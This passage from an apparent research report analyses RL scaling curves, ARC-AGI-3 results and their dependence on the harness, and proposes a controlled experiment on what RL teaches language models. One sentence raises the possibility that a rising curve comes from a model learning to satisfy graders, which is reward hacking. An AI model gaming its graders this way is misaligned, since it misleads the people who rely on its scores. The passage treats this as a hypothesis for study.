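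A percentage can't rise above 100, so a log-linear trend has to bend eventually. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the score before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the amount of computing power used, *C*ₘ is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a halfway point at 1,000 hours and a *B* of 1, would score 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The curve is nearly log-linear around the halfway point, so a company that looked only at that stretch could miss the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a run to predict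 its later scores, including those of a run that took 100,000 hours. Some training choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it.

In his December essay, Patel complained that RL has no well-fitted public trend like the one for pre-training. That is too strong, given the curves Khatri and colleagues had published two months earlier, but those curves predict success on new problems similar to the training problems, not a model's general usefulness. Patel also cited an estimate by Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, that RL would need about a million times more computing power to match the improvement between two GPT generations. This is consistent with log-linear growth, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same improvement, because a million-fold increase is six such steps.

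A smooth curve also fits each claim about what RL teaches. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 task families and its average score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training. The model could be learning separate skills, with 20 more families going from 0% to 100% at each step. Its general reasoning could be improving, raising its success rate by 20 points in every family. If the tasks are long and provide feedback along the way, it could be getting quicker at working out how each program behaves. A model learning to satisfy graders could also produce the same curve.

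Plotting each family separately would show whether the gains came in jumps, but even gradual gains could come from practising each family. The curves for families left out of training matter more, and Cheng and colleagues found them harder to predict.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games are the closest thing to a public test of whether leading models can learn an unfamiliar environment. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the games were released in March 2026, people could solve all 135 environments, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

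These percentages are not shares of games won. At the benchmark's release, the score for a completed level was

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25% on the level. One that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions would score 7.8%, and one that needed 26% more would score about 63%. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra could therefore in principle come entirely from playing more efficiently. In practice it probably also reflects more completed levels, but the squaring makes progress look more sudden than a count of levels would.

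Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. The table shows Astra's scores at four reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
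|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The comparable figures for the two OpenAI models are 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%. The older model's score also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could retain its reasoning and compress old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score as 38.3%. This is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than three, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

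Changing the harness doesn't change a model's weights, so these gains involved no further training. They suggest that the models were discovering things during a game and played much better when they kept what they had found. But retained reasoning also includes plans and calculations that a model would otherwise have to repeat, so not all of the gain can count as learning.

ARC Prize's observations fit both general reasoning and learning in context. It reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Working out a new game's rules from the results of its actions is learning in context. Writing those rules compactly and planning with them is closer to general reasoning.

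The results also fit the skills reading, since a developer can train on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better reasoning, and nobody has shown that Anthropic trained on the test's own games. But on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them during play. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, although his benchmark can't show what Anthropic used. A drop on one game is thin evidence, but narrow skills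 would produce that kind of result.

Even if Astra's result is entirely due to better learning, it isn't clear how much RL contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, RL and alignment together. Better pre-training might have provided more of the necessary ability, and RL might then have made that ability reliable. OpenAI has published no ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra before RL, so the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is between two finished products that may differ in every stage of training.

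## An experiment that could separate the three claims

A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of RL by training copies of one base model in different ways and testing them all on the same unfamiliar tasks. The design below is this report's own, though its parts come from published studies. None of the studies covered here combines them all.

### Five ways to train one model

The base model should have open training data, so that researchers can search it for anything that resembles the test tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suitable model family. Its pre-training and mid-training data are published, and its developers checked a set of RL problems for overlap with that data. Every copy starts from the same snapshot and gets the same amount of computing power.

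| Training | Task families | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| RL, few families | 8 | A correct answer |
| RL, many families | 256 | A correct answer |
| Meta-RL | 256 | Correct answers over five linked attempts |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 256 | No reward; the model imitates its own correct answers |
| RL with random rewards | 8 or 256 | Chance |

No row in this table represents one of the three claims, because ordinary RL on many families might teach the model to learn, and meta-RL might teach it only skills.

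Methods given equal computing power can take different numbers of training steps, because generating rollouts also uses computing power. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team spent about 14 times as much computing power on generating rollouts as on updating the weights. The total for rejection fine-tuning should therefore include the failed attempts it discards, and the total for meta-RL should include rereading its earlier attempts. Hours are a poor measure of computing power because linked attempts cannot run in parallel, so they take longer for the same amount of computation.

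The meta-RL copy also needs a rule for weighting early attempts against late ones. *MAGE* (2026), a meta-RL method for language agents, rewards only the last attempt. That would be a bad choice here because the first-attempt score is half of the comparison, and training would not reward success on that attempt. Adding up the rewards from all five attempts would. Jiang and colleagues found that the best discount on later rewards differed between games, so researchers should choose the weighting using the training families before they look at any test results.

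Every training family should include some easy problems. Without them, a copy might score badly on new families only because its training had stalled. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Methods that made rewards denser, encouraged variety or improved credit assignment all failed, but adding easier examples let the model eventually solve the hard task.

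### New families and five attempts

Experimenters should write the rules for the test families after the base model's data have been collected and the training families fixed. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are a good precedent. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and a factory could use only two special kinds of part, which ruled out many ordinary programming tricks.

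For example, the model could write programs for an invented machine that sorts parcels. The prompt explains all but two of the machine's instructions. After the model writes a program, a simulator runs it and logs where each parcel went. Careful reasoning helps from the first attempt, but the model can only learn what the two unexplained instructions do by reading the logs.

Each of the five attempts should use the same machine but a different sorting problem. If the problem stayed the same, a model could score well by repeating any answer marked correct. If each new guess had a 10% chance of being right, the model would be right on the fifth attempt 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time without having learned anything about the machine. The model should also make all five attempts, even if it succeeds early. Stopping at the first success, as Jiang and colleagues did, gives the share of tasks solved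 on or before the last attempt, not the success rate on that attempt.

The number of test families limits precision more than the number of problems does. If success rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 40 families has a standard error of about 3 points (20/√40), however many problems each family contains. Testing every copy on the same families makes comparisons between copies more precise, because a family that is hard for one copy will usually be hard for the others.

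### What the controls remove

A model may do better on its fifth attempt only because it has seen more problems of the same type and got used to the format. To control for this, researchers can replace each feedback log with one from an unrelated machine. The model still makes five attempts and reads as much text, but the logs contain nothing useful.

*RLEF* (2024) used this control on Llama models trained with RL to repair their programs over up to three attempts. After training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% of test problems with linked attempts, compared with 30.3% when it wrote the same number of separate answers. When the feedback came from a faulty program for a different problem, the models repaired fewer errors and pass@1 fell. Pass@10 fell only slightly, which suggests that the models were now trying one plausible program after another. Each series still ended when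 a program passed the visible tests, so the model could infer from a request for another program that the last one had failed. Running all five attempts, even after a program passes, removes this clue.

Scrambling the logs removes information, but it can also confuse the model. A third condition with no logs would show how much of any drop in performance comes from each.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but training on them can still make a model's answers tidier or concentrate them on its usual methods. Comparing the other copies with the random-reward copies removes any gains from these effects. A real checker rewards only answers it can parse, so training with it also teaches the answer format, which purely random rewards do not. Giving the random rewards only to answers the checker can parse would correct this.

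This control needs two versions, because the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues argue that such rewards can improve results on a narrow set of mathematics prompts but damage a model's abilities when the prompts are broad. One random-reward control should therefore use the same 8 families as the copy trained on 8, and the other the same 256 families as the copy trained on 256.

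Each version also needs many runs. Mao and colleagues ran random-reward training eight times from the first mid-training snapshot of OLMo 2 that they tested. Four runs raised accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, so a researcher with one run would have had an even chance of missing the effect. Across twelve mid-training snapshots, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

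The experiment also cannot rely on earlier null results. *Olmo 3* reports that random rewards brought no gain on its benchmarks, and cites this as evidence that the test problems had not leaked into the training text. But Mao and colleagues found large gains on synthetic arithmetic in some later mid-training snapshots from the same model family.

Real rewards also sharpen a model towards correct answers in particular, which chance cannot do. The rejection fine-tuning copy measures that effect.

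To separate elicitation from creation, the researchers would give the base model 1,024 attempts at each test problem and the trained copies 16, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Giving the base model fewer attempts could miss problems it can already solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails 32 attempts in a row 72% of the time, yet *Olmo 3* treats a rise in pass@32 on AIME as a sign that RL had pushed the model beyond its initial abilities.

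To find out whether the base model could already learn from feedback, researchers would have to sample many complete series from it, because single answers cannot show this. They would then look for the trained copy's strategy, such as trying an unexplained instruction to see what it does.

### Reading the results

All the percentages in this table are invented. They show success on new families.

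| What training taught | First attempt | Fifth attempt, true feedback | Fifth attempt, scrambled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Skills only | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| General reasoning | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| Learning to learn | 10% | 45% | 12% |
| A mixture | 25% | 50% | 27% |

A copy that learned only skills would look exactly like the base model here, and so would a copy whose training had failed. Testing both on new problems from the trained families would distinguish them, because the copy with skills might solve 70% of those.

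The copy that reasons better starts 20 points above the base model, but both gain 4 points by the fifth attempt. The copy that learned to learn starts no higher than the base model and gains 35 points. It gains only 2 when the feedback is scrambled, so its improvement depends on the information in the logs.

In the mixed case, the copy finishes 36 points above the base model. It led by 15 points on the first attempt. The other 21 come from faster improvement, since the copy gained 25 points over the series and the base model gained 4. The copy also removed a third of its initial errors, compared with about 4% for the base model, so their different starting scores don't explain why it improved more.

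The controls can then divide the 15-point gain on the first attempt. Suppose the random-reward copy scores 16% and the rejection fine-tuning copy 20%. Then about 6 points of the gain required no information about correct answers, and another 4 could have come from practising solutions the model could already produce. That leaves about 5 points for RL itself. This division is rough because the effects may not simply add together.

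The mixed copy's 21 points of faster improvement might also come just from better reasoning. A better first program produces a more useful log, whereas the log from a program that crashes on its first line contains almost no information about the machine. To check, researchers could give every copy the same four prewritten attempts with their logs and have it write only the fifth. If the mixed copy still improved more over its usual first-attempt score than the other copies did over theirs, it would be better at using feedback. If its advantage disappeared, it had mainly been better at producing informative attempts.

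If ordinary RL on 256 families produced 25% and 50%, RL on separate attempts would have taught both abilities. If ordinary RL produced 25% and 29%, and only meta-RL reached 50%, the faster learning would have come from rewarding linked attempts.

### A large stock of skills or a general ability

A model could score 25% on its first attempts at new families without general reasoning. Suppose a trained model has only separate skills, and each training family has a 0.1% chance of needing the same procedure as a given test family. The model solves 80% of problems in test families that match a training family and 10% in the rest.

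| Training families | Test families with a match | Average score from skills alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 25.8% |

A set of 256 narrow skills could therefore produce the whole first-attempt gain in the mixed case. Testing this requires the scores of individual families, because the average cannot rule it out. If the model learned only narrow skills, about a fifth of the families would score near 80% and the others near 10%. A general ability would instead raise the scores of most families by a moderate amount.

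The design of the test set can help distinguish skills from general reasoning. Half of the test families would reuse procedures from training families, disguised with new names and settings. People who had not seen the training families would write the other half, and the ARC Prize Foundation's comparison of program lengths could detect accidental matches. Skills would help only with the disguised families, while general reasoning would help with both halves. If the model has learned general reasoning, its gain on the unrelated half should appear well before the training set is large enough to contain many matches.

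Keeping the computing power fixed adds another test. With 256 families instead of 8, the model practises each family only 1/32 as much. Its scores on the trained families should fall if it is learning separate skills, but hold up better if it is learning something the families share, because practice in one then helps with the others. In *Olmo 3*, a run that mixed mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat improved in all of these areas, but less in each than a run devoted to that area. We would expect this result if separate skills were competing for training, but four broad areas are too few to settle the matter.

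### Cost and limits

The experiment would need 36 runs, with four each for ordinary RL on 8, 32 and 256 families, meta-RL and rejection fine-tuning, and eight for each of the two random-reward versions. The Olmo team's first RL run for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 15 days, and a repeat with better software took 6. At 6 days each, the 36 runs would occupy a cluster like Olmo's for 216 days. A pilot could use far less compute, since the experiments in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* ran on a single machine with four processors.

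However, small models may give different results from large ones. In *RLEF*, ordinary RL on single answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score with linked attempts from 27.5% to 32.9%, but raised its score with separate answers only from 25.9% to 27.3%. Training without linked attempts therefore seems to have made the model better at using feedback. The 8-billion-parameter model's score with linked attempts rose only from 10.5% to 10.9%, so an experiment on that model alone would have missed most of this effect.

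The choice of snapshot could matter as much as size. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 snapshots that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A general conclusion would require repeating the full experiment on at least one other base model.

No test family can be completely new, either. Sun and colleagues' factories work much like finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science textbooks, so pre-training text must contain plenty about the underlying idea. Writing the rules late prevents the model from having memorised solutions, but does not stop it from having seen the ideas behind them. The result would therefore show transfer over a measured distance, not transfer to something entirely unfamiliar.

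The problem families should be neither too hard nor too easy. Sun and colleagues sorted 14 kinds of factory puzzle into four levels of difficulty, and even GPT-5 solved nothing at the hardest level. Families that hard would make every copy look equally bad, while a copy that already solves 90% of the problems in a family can gain only 10 points. Researchers could choose families that the base model solves between 5% and 20% of the time. They would use separate problems for the selection and the test, so that lucky scores during selection don't bias the results. A much stronger model would need harder families, so its results wouldn't be directly comparable with the small model's.
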